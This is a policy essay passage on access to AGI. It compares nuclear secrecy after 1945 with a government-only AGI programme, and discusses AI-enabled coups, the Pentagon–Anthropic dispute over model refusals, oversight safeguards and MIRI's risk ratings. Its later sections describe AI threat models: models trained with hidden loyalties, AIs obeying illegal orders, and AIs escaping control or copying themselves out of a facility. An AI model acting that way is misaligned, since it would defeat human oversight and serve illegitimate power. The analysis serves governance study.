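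Truman announced the bomb on August 6, 1945, the day it destroyed Hiroshima. Six days later the government published a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report was very selective about the research knowledge it released. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the editing through Smyth's letters. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, allowed basic nuclear physics but required the removal of the work on bomb design, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. The report included only two paragraphs on the plutonium works at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves argued that an average scientist couldn't do the metallurgy or chemistry anyway without supplies he couldn't get. Presumably, foreign governments that could get those supplies would have gained the most from the omitted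 material.

The report also set limits on what the project's own staff could discuss. Thousands of them were about to leave secret jobs, and Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more than the report did would face penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked Smyth to name more people in the report, because he feared that scientists who felt denied credit would reveal secrets when they tried to claim it.

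People still argue about whether the Smyth Report was honest. An article in Princeton Alumni Weekly, *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls it brilliantly misleading because it dwells on the physics, which was relatively simple. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, that the report published what security allowed, as its foreword promised. Von Hippel is right that leaving things out is different from making them up, but the report still gave the public a lopsided picture. Chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters about it for years.

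The War Department hoped to keep a large role in peacetime, and Truman at first backed its May-Johnson bill. The bill would have set up a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and punished security violations with ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Many of the project's scientists had put up with military control during the war but did not want it to continue. Their four main sites sent people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society, and Truman dropped the bill by the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. Groves objected to its weak security rules and to civilians having custody of the bombs, but Truman signed an amended version on August 1, 1946.

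The scientists won civilian control but lost on secrecy. They had rebelled against a bill that carried a ten-year prison term, and the final law's penalties were harsher. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. As passed, the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed up to 20 years in prison for passing secrets to benefit a foreign country, and death if the offender meant to injure the United States.

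The Act also created Restricted Data, a category that covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) or using that material to generate power. This data was secret by default, until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it could safely be public. The definition didn't depend on who had produced the data, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own, without seeing a government document, had produced Restricted Data. If Congress wrote an AGI statute on the 1946 model, it could make a private laboratory's training methods secret, which today's ordinary classification rules cannot do. The laboratory would certainly object on First Amendment grounds.

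The Commission also owned all fissionable material in the country, whoever had made it, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. It could distribute small amounts for research and medicine, but never enough for any one applicant to build a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who handled it unsafely. No company could use atomic energy commercially until 90 days after the Commission had reported to Congress on the social, political, economic and international effects. Congress also told the Commission to issue only nonexclusive licences and to refuse or restrict any that would foster a monopoly, a safeguard that the government's selection of AI companies in 2026 lacked.

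The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on January 1, 1947. Civilian ownership did less for civilian users than McMahon's supporters had hoped. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes how the agency devoted most of its money and attention to the Cold War and did not divide its budget about equally between weapons and peaceful uses until 1966. The Commission held almost the entire weapons stockpile under Truman, but the armed forces got custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower onward.

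### Britain's exclusion and return

Britain had a strong claim to share in the technology. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, four months before a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences agreed, and British scientists later joined the American project. Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms in the *Quebec Agreement*, signed on August 19, 1943. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties.

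Access under the agreement depended on the kind of knowledge. Scientists working on the same part of the project in the two countries could exchange everything. A joint committee would decide case by case what could be exchanged about the design and operation of large plants. Churchill also gave up any post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. He accepted these terms during the war, although they were weak for a country that would want plants of its own.

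In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides chose to end it. In November 1945 Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". An internal State Department history, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how quickly this cooperation broke down. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. Truman answered that the memorandum's phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant designs for plutonium plants. American officials also worried that plants in Britain would be too exposed to attack. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated much more eagerly on raw materials, where they gained,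 than on sharing information that would help Britain.

Congress then passed the 1946 Act, which barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have written the law as he did if he had known about the agreement.

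Britain still had some uranium to bargain with. An interim deal in July 1946 split new ore equally between Britain and the United States, and by 1947 Britain was piling up more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got exchanges of information in what became nine agreed areas. Arneson concedes that Washington shared less than the British wanted, and attributes this to the Act. In 1951 Congress amended the Act with *Public Law 235*, which allowed some exchange of Restricted Data with other countries under tight conditions.

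On October 3, 1952, Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia. It tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which made the United States much keener to pool scientific resources with its allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow exchanges of weapon design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified at the time, and the two governments signed an agreement that July.

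The 1958 rule made some sense, since sharing weapons information is less dangerous when the recipient already has the bomb. But it also meant that an ally qualified for American help by showing that it could build a bomb without it. This may have given France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, a reason to develop its own weapons.

Espionage was a serious argument for keeping the British out. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging Soviet spy known at the time, had worked at Los Alamos on the British team, and his arrest in 1950 set back talks on closer cooperation. But Fuchs had passed on most of the important information before Congress excluded Britain.

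### Isotopes for hospitals and laboratories

The day after Truman signed the Act, the army sent a small unit of carbon-14 from its reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to a cancer hospital in St. Louis. *Use of Isotopes in Industry* (Bizzell 1965) records this as the first formal shipment of isotopes from the reactor. Radioactive isotopes are unstable variants of elements, and researchers can follow them through a plant or a human body by the radiation they give off. Scientists could get only small amounts before the war, but the reactor made plenty, and by 1955 the Commission had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments (Creager 2013, *Life Atomic*).

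Isotopes were an output of the programme, like the influenza drug in the earlier example. A hospital could treat patients with them without learning how to build a reactor. They were also good publicity, and dozens of reporters watched the first shipment leave.

Foreign scientists had to wait another year. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) found that the army was not the main obstacle. Groves was willing to supply Britain and Canada, his wartime partners, and in October 1946 he wrote to a British laboratory that had waited months for a little radioactive phosphorus for biological research. The orders arrived too late to ship before the new civilian Commission took over, and the Commission put off deciding. By March 1947 people in 20 countries had asked to buy isotopes. That summer, after congresses in Stockholm and Oxford, an American scientist in Copenhagen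 reported that European biologists now saw the United States as much like the Soviet Union in scientific matters.

None of the isotopes on offer could directly help anyone build a bomb, but the commissioners worried about indirect effects, such as foreign scientists gaining experience that would help them develop atomic energy. One commissioner, Lewis Strauss, argued that if the Commission wouldn't ship isotopes to Russia, it shouldn't ship them abroad at all, because it couldn't control where they ended up. But exports would win goodwill and might help the United States get uranium. An internal memorandum added that the orders would be useful intelligence, because if a well-known foreign physicist never applied for isotopes, one might ask what he was working on instead. The Commission voted to allow exports in the summer of 1947, though not unanimously.

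The export programme put medicine and biology first because the public saw them as civilian and physics as military. Even so, shipments to Norway and Finland led to accusations in Congress in 1949 that the Commission was endangering national security. Britain and Canada soon began selling their own isotopes with fewer restrictions, so foreign laboratories no longer needed American permission.

### Reactors for companies and friendly governments

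American companies waited longer than hospitals for access to nuclear technology. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, talked publicly about a partnership with industry, but for years security restrictions kept out all but a few industry committees looking for commercial opportunities. In December 1951 government engineers in Idaho produced a token amount of electricity from an experimental reactor.

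President Eisenhower changed the policy with his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. By then, secrecy had lost much of its value because the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and Buck writes that the United States had enough uranium for its own military needs.

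The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and see more technical data, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission also created a tier of access between secret and public, in which companies with an access permit and cleared staff could see some Restricted Data. A 1963 issue of the Commission's *Isotopes and Radiation Technology* listed where permit holders could order classified reports. The Commission had declassified most of the reactor literature as early as 1955, so companies soon needed no permit to read much of it.

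In August 1955 more than 1,400 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva for the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments that had kept reactor data secret for a decade competed to present it. The United States also signed separate agreements with friendly countries to supply research reactors, fuel and training, in several cases before the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower had proposed, opened in 1957. It made no such agreement with the Soviet Union, though the two governments arranged some exchanges of scientists and unclassified information in 1959.

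The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957, with a reactor developed from a submarine's. In December 1963, an American utility for the first time ordered a nuclear plant purely because it expected the plant to compete with coal or oil. Congress did not let companies own the fuel until 1964, 18 years after the first Act. Secrecy accounts for only part of that delay, since prototype reactors in several countries kept running into technical trouble well after the information was public.

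### What secrecy gained and lost

Some people inside the project predicted fairly well how long the American lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, told the secretary of war that it would last no more than three or four years. They also thought a free country couldn't keep the secret for long, and wanted an international agreement before an arms race began. According to an earlier edition of the U.S. Department of Energy's history, industrialists who had built the plants estimated the lead in production facilities at three to ten years. Groves expected up to twenty, largely because he thought the Soviet Union had little good uranium.

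The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It had help from Fuchs and other agents, who, according to the Department of Energy, had been reporting on the project since 1942. If that date is right, Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb almost three years before Truman was briefed. Stalin hardly reacted when Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon.

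The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If so, perfect secrecy might have extended the American lead from four years to five or six. The rest of the lead came from work that espionage couldn't replace, since the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. The Hiroshima bombing itself revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work.

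During the war, the project's leaders kept it secret from Germany because they feared a German bomb. They learned only late in the war that the German effort had stalled in 1942. Their caution was reasonable, since they could not have known this earlier, but they were hiding the project from a rival that had already stopped competing. An AGI programme might have just as much trouble judging its rivals' progress.

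The monopoly brought the United States surprisingly little diplomatic benefit. In the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and then give up its bombs in stages. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs abolished first, and said that negotiations could not be fair while one side had a monopoly. It abstained from the vote on the plan that December, and the plan failed soon afterwards. A government that offers to share a technology that only it has should expect similar suspicion.

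Secrecy also did harm at home, most clearly over radiation. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat 82 nautical miles from the test area, and several of the crew needed hospital treatment. This was probably how most of the public learned that fallout was a worldwide danger. The Commission had started a global study of fallout in autumn 1953 but kept its existence secret until January 1956, by which time people had good reason to doubt official reassurances.

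*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that nuclear power lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared invisible radiation, and that a secret, military AGI project would meet the same suspicion. The association was surely real, but the timing doesn't fit very well. By the end of 1974, nearly three decades after Hiroshima, American utilities had 233 reactors running, under construction or on order. Later accidents and rising costs probably hurt the industry more than its military origins did.

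### India's test

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956. The United States supplied the heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It built its own plant to extract the plutonium, using a chemical process that the United States had by then declassified.

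The agreements predated the international inspection system and gave Canada no effective way to enforce the promise. India said it had kept its word because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase was less absurd in 1974 than it sounds now, because the US Atomic Energy Commission had been setting off nuclear explosions since 1961 to test their use in moving earth and extracting natural gas.

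Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and from 1975 the main exporting countries met to agree on stricter rules for nuclear exports. But they could not take back the reactor or what Indian scientists had learned while training abroad.

Dozens of countries received reactors or training through Atoms for Peace and never built a bomb, so it would be wrong to call the program a failure. The Soviet Union had got its bomb during the earlier period of strict secrecy, and India had capable physicists who might have reached the same point later without help. The narrower lesson is that when a supplier can't reverse a transfer and the recipient breaks a promise about peaceful use, the supplier can do little except cut off future help.

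### How far the comparison holds for AGI

The nuclear case is the best precedent for a military programme that succeeds, and parts of it should apply to AGI. Groves's method in the Smyth Report was to publish the theory that competitors would soon work out anyway and keep back the engineering. This would suit an AGI programme that wanted credit without revealing much. An AGI programme also seems likely to release outputs before the technology itself. It could hand out medicines as the Commission handed out isotopes, and for the same mixture of motives. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer other states peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects is close to the Atoms for Peace bargain, and has the same weakness once the benefits include anything with a military use.

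The controls of 1946 depended on the physical nature of the material. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and a gram can be in only one laboratory at a time. The Commission could weigh what it had lent, keep each applicant below the amount needed for a bomb, and demand the material back. A model's weights are a file, so a thief can take a copy while the original stays in place, and then make many more. The AGI programme could not usefully lend out a small, harmless part of a model, as the Commission could with a few grams of material, unless it built a weaker model for the purpose.

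Hosted access restores some of that control, and it resembles the leased reactor fuel of the 1950s more than the bomb. The government owned the fuel and let private companies use it. An AGI programme that hosts its model could similarly stop serving a customer. Giving an ally the weights would be more like Canada supplying India with a reactor, except that the ally could quickly copy the weights.

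A more fundamental difference is that the bomb had one use, whereas Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be valuable in countless fields. This is their main objection to a Manhattan Project for AGI. They prefer the Apollo moon programme as a model because it was public and civilian-led. Apollo is a useful guide to how openly a programme could work, but not to who should get the result, because NASA shared spin-off technologies with industry but did not share the moon rockets themselves.

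The point about single use also applies only to the bomb. Fission had many uses, and the same reactor could make medical isotopes, electricity and plutonium. Officials dealt with this by sorting materials and activities. They could release carbon-14 and withhold plutonium, or fill a biologist's order before a physicist's. With AGI, officials would have to sort requests instead, and a request about a virus may look the same from a vaccine laboratory as from a weapons laboratory.

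In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors verifying a limit on AI would therefore have to look into a country's economic and military secrets together. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might work for drones or targeting systems, but it is harder to see how it would work for a general model when civilian and military customers use the same one.

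A rival's progress towards AGI would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. The US Air Force picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific within days of the Soviet test, so American officials knew their monopoly had ended. A rival that trained an AGI in an ordinary-looking data centre would produce no fallout. Officials might keep restricting a model to protect a lead that no longer existed, and nobody outside the government would be well placed to correct them.

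Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Few companies can make them, officials can count them and stop them at a border, and training a frontier model takes a great many. They also limit the use of stolen weights, because a thief with few chips could run only a few copies of an AGI, while the programme ran millions.

But the need for chips is less fixed than the need for plutonium. Physics limits how far a better bomb design can reduce the material needed, while better training methods keep lowering the number of chips a given capability requires. Chessen and Martell also expect China to make up for American export controls partly by using older chips in larger numbers and using all its chips more efficiently. Groves made a related mistake about uranium. He knew the Soviet Union would need a great deal of it, but he misjudged how soon it would find enough in Central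 Asia and the parts of Europe its army had just occupied.

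## Access for the government alone

A military-led programme would serve only the government at first, because classification would keep the weights secret from the day training began. Officials could then leave that restriction in place. Supporters of this approach worry mostly about foreign rivals, while opponents worry about what the government might do to its own citizens.

### How a government-only programme would run

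No official plan for such a programme exists, but the rules for other secret work suggest how it might operate. The model would run in guarded data centres, on networks disconnected from the public internet. A cloud company might own the buildings, as long as its technicians held clearances. Very few people would be able to copy the weights. Everyone else, including senior officers, would have hosted access from a secure room, and the programme could log what they asked.

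The programme would also have to decide what each group could use the model for. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommend that AI companies divide access to their own unreleased models into tiers, based on what people need for their work and possibly on security clearance. A board and a separate team would supervise this through technical monitoring and human review. The recommendations are for companies, but the authors note that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project. A government version might look something like this:

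| Users | Likely uses | Likely access |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's researchers | Testing the model, training its successor | The weights, and versions without safeguards |
| Armed forces | Planning, logistics, cyber operations, weapons design | Hosted access on classified networks, with few refusals |
| Intelligence agencies | Analysing intercepted messages, finding software flaws | Hosted access on their own networks |
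| Civilian departments | Medical research, benefits, tax, disaster relief | A weaker version on ordinary office networks, or finished outputs |
| Congress | Oversight | Briefings, unless a law provides more |

Civilian departments would probably get the least access. Few of their staff hold clearances, and scientists at a food-safety laboratory would make little use of a model they could reach only from a locked room in another building.

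The Pentagon already splits access roughly this way with commercial models. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the platform passed a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil joined on August 31, 2026. The platform handles sensitive information but nothing classified, and Navy guidance forbids staff to enter personal or health data. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the NSA and another defence agency help test each model's security first, and that OpenAI doesn't train its commercial models on what staff type in. Officials don't intend to use the platform's models in combat and are developing separate systems for that on classified networks.

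Most of the work on GenAI.mil is paperwork, but the gains can be large. Nine writers in an Army corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The Pentagon told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

The Pentagon announced its ChatGPT partnership in February, so staff waited almost seven months for a product the public already had. Security testing may explain part of the delay. A government programme that owned its model could skip the contract negotiations, but it would still have to approve each new version for each network, so its civil servants might be using last year's model.

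Agencies can also lose access through decisions aimed at others. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026), citing Axios, reports that in April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though its parent, the defence department, had told contractors to stop doing business with the company. Axios's sources expected the White House and Anthropic to turn next to access for agencies outside the Pentagon. A week after the June 12 export order, which was aimed at foreigners, the NSA told some analysts that they would lose Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026). The agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for security researchers.

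A military-led programme would not depend on a company's scheme in this way, but it would still need the company's people. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* repeats a Financial Times report, based on one anonymous source, that Anthropic sent engineers to help the NSA adopt Mythos. If the report is right, even the government's most technically skilled agency wanted the developers' help.

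### The case for keeping it inside government

The argument for a government monopoly on AGI has three premises: AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals, wider use would leak the technology to those rivals, and the government can protect AGI better than anyone else.

An advantage is decisive if rivals cannot offset it in time. An AGI that found unknown flaws in every important network could disable an enemy's defences before a war began, and millions of copies could do decades of weapons research in a few years. The best-known evidence for such abilities is doubtful. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood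 an account of red-team testing.

Even a real lead in capability would not be decisive by itself. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, for example, won few concessions from the Soviet Union. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists turning the lead into a decisive advantage as a separate problem that a national project would have to solve. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for using the advantage without resorting to violence, taking away adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation, but she concedes that this may be impossible.

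The premise about leaks is stronger. Each additional user might distil the model or find a way around its safeguards, which is a reason to keep the number of users small, whoever employs them. But restricting access to the government would not keep the number small. The defence department alone has more than three million personnel, and it intends GenAI.mil for all of them. Clearances reduce the risk from each person but don't remove it. Klaus Fuchs was cleared to work at Los Alamos and passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. If leaks are the main concern, fifty vetted scientists at a university, with every request logged, might be safer than a million federal employees.

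The government can probably help protect a model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing weights. In a Forethought research note on centralising Western AGI development, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar agree that a single project would probably have more to spend on security and fewer systems to defend. But it would be a more tempting target, and adversaries might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. The government could provide the same protection to private laboratories, or require them to pay for it. So this premise is a reason to put the government in charge of guarding the weights, but it does little to settle who should be allowed to send requests to the model.

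Someone could accept all three premises and still reject a government monopoly, because the conclusion also depends on the government doing less harm with sole access than other people would with shared access. Supporters tend to assume this.

### How sole access could endanger democracy

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader who could use AI systems for most military, police, analytical and clerical work would need far fewer people to cooperate.

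*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, develops this argument in detail. Its authors describe three routes by which a small group could seize power:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and would not refuse an illegal order.
- A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other institutions then adopt, trusting it to be neutral.
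- A few people could have sole use of capabilities that help in a coup, such as planning, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design.

A government-only programme would make the government the sole user of AGI. Putting the military in charge increases the risk that the AGI will be openly loyal to its commanders, because a chain of command exists to ensure that orders are carried out. Human soldiers have a legal duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and some do. A model will refuse such orders only if its developers train it to, and in a military-led programme the developers would be in the same chain of command.

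Having only one project also makes hidden loyalties harder to find. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if all the leading engineers work in one place, few independent people have both the skill to discover a planted loyalty and a reason to expose it. The project would face no commercial pressure to sell its best model. Because the president has limited time, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any of several competitors would. These are the main reasons for their tentative case against centralising.

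Secrecy would make abuse hard to challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages, or was about to. People whom a classified model had flagged as a threat would have the same difficulty. Stix and colleagues describe how a company that uses its best models only internally could similarly build up great economic and political power before anybody outside noticed. The armed forces could hide more, since disclosing classified information is a crime.

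Defenders of government-only access argue that a government at least has elections, courts and a constitution, while a company with the only AGI would answer mainly to its shareholders. That is a fair point against a private monopoly (covered under access for selected companies), but not against having several developers. Another defence is that a coup still needs physical force, because somebody has to guard the data centres and arrest the judges, and robots cannot yet do that at scale. This makes a sudden AI coup unlikely in the near future, but it does less to rule out slow abuse that needs no soldiers. An incumbent could use the model to search for crimes by opponents, predict which districts to contest and draft orders just inside the law.

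### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to a test case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over two uses of Claude. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. When the Pentagon renegotiated, it demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered frontier models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their rights.

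The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

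Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical of the evidence. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider, pointing out that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. On November 20 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

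For a defence official, the dispute is a good argument for building a government model. An army that rents its AI can find in the middle of a war that the supplier objects to an operation, and it seems odd for a company to decide which operations an elected government may carry out. But the argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths within minutes, while a refusal to monitor the general population leaves the government time to go to Congress or a court.

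The public knows about the dispute only because the Pentagon had to negotiate with a supplier. A military-led programme would not need a supplier's permission to run domestic surveillance, and no chief executive could publish an objection. "All lawful purposes" would also be a weaker limit than it appears, because the executive branch's own lawyers would usually decide in secret what was lawful.

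Anthropic's refusal was still a weak check on the Pentagon, because Anthropic was only one of many suppliers. Anthropic lost the business, and by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

### Proposed safeguards and where they fail

Most people who worry about a government monopoly on AGI propose constraining it rather than forbidding it. Their proposals are sensible, but nearly all depend on the cooperation of the people they are supposed to restrain.

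Congress could write limits on use into the programme's founding law, require reports and cut off funding. But its members would depend on the programme for information. Warner's remark about Mythos shows that this can go wrong even when the witness is friendly and the senator specialises in intelligence. The president may also tell very few members, as the law on covert action already lets him limit notice to eight of them in extraordinary circumstances. Control of the budget is a stronger power, unless the programme earns its own income. Davidson and Hadshar suggest restricting a central project's right to make money and to spend it on lobbying, advertising or media companies. Congress would find such a restriction easiest to pass before the programme had anything to sell.

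**A governing board.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts. The project's staff would report to it at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a danger list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

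These arrangements are better suited to accidents than to abuse. A fast line to the White House would help if a model tried to copy itself out of the facility, but it would be of little use if the White House had given the improper order. The board would vote on models and permissions, so it might never learn what an official asked an approved model. Its members would be in a weak position if the president could dismiss them.

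**Dissent by staff.** She also proposes letting a worried engineer raise a formal objection through a representative who keeps the engineer's name secret, and requiring somebody to resolve it. Whistleblower law would protect staff who reasonably believed that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. These measures would help while many people work on the project, but less so as the programme handed research over to its own models, because the engineers who might have objected would no longer see the work.

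Logging every request would deter ordinary misuse well, such as an analyst looking up a former girlfriend. It would do little to deter the head of the programme, who could choose who reads the logs, or run a second copy of the weights on machines that keep no records. There would also be too many requests for people to read, so an AI system would have to do most of the checking, and investigators would need some reason to trust it. Sending a copy of the logs to an inspector outside the defence department would solve part of this, though the intelligence agencies would surely resist.

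The coup researchers want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to let outsiders test for hidden loyalties. This directly addresses the problem of the obedient workforce. But the appeals court has just accepted that a model's refusals can make it a national security risk. A defence department that fought for that ruling is unlikely to build a model that might refuse its commanders' orders unless a law requires it to. Coups tend to happen when the legality of an order is in dispute, so the law would also have to specify what the model should do in that situation.

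**Rival projects.** Davidson and Hadshar argue that checks inside a single project would be policies that its leaders could reverse, whereas a company facing competitors must keep selling good products to survive. Other developers could examine the government's claims, offer the public a comparable model and hire people who resign in protest. Rival projects are the only safeguard on the list that doesn't need the programme's permission. But rivals compete to please the government too, as Anthropic discovered. They may also race each other and cut corners on safety, although Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could limit this. The safeguard disappears if the programme takes the chips that its rivals need.

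If Congress did approve a military-led programme, keeping some private developers near the frontier would probably protect the public more than any oversight board would. Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan for a single project that comes close to being robust enough. They also ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had great power, and nobody has given a convincing answer.

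### MIRI's ratings and the case for a halt

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with three alternatives. In their US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. They rate each scenario's risk of four disasters:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
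| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The main advantage of government-only access is its low risk rating for misuse. A central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep its models away from terrorists. But Barnett and Scher use "misuse" mainly for rogue or careless actors. A government that turned the model on its own citizens would come under "bad lock-in", meaning that the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the project's risk of bad lock-in as high.

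Restricting access also does nothing to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals of its own and people cannot stop it. That danger begins inside the laboratory, before any decision about release. Secrecy might increase it, because fewer outsiders could test the model and find its faults.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they think AI developers do not understand how their systems work and have no reliable way to control a superintelligent one. They think humans would probably go extinct if anyone, in any country, built superintelligence soon. A national project would be in a race, so it would have strong reasons to continue when it should stop. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor AI chips and stop dangerous work, and then to keep that work halted until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which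 might take decades. They admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy.

The ratings are judgments, and most of them follow from that view of how hard it is to control advanced AI. Experts disagree widely about this, and Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". A reader who thinks control is fairly easy would lower the project's score for loss of control and find a halt much less attractive. The high ratings for war and lock-in would mostly stay the same, because a model that obeys perfectly is just as useful for starting a war or keeping a dictator in power.

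### Sabotage by rivals

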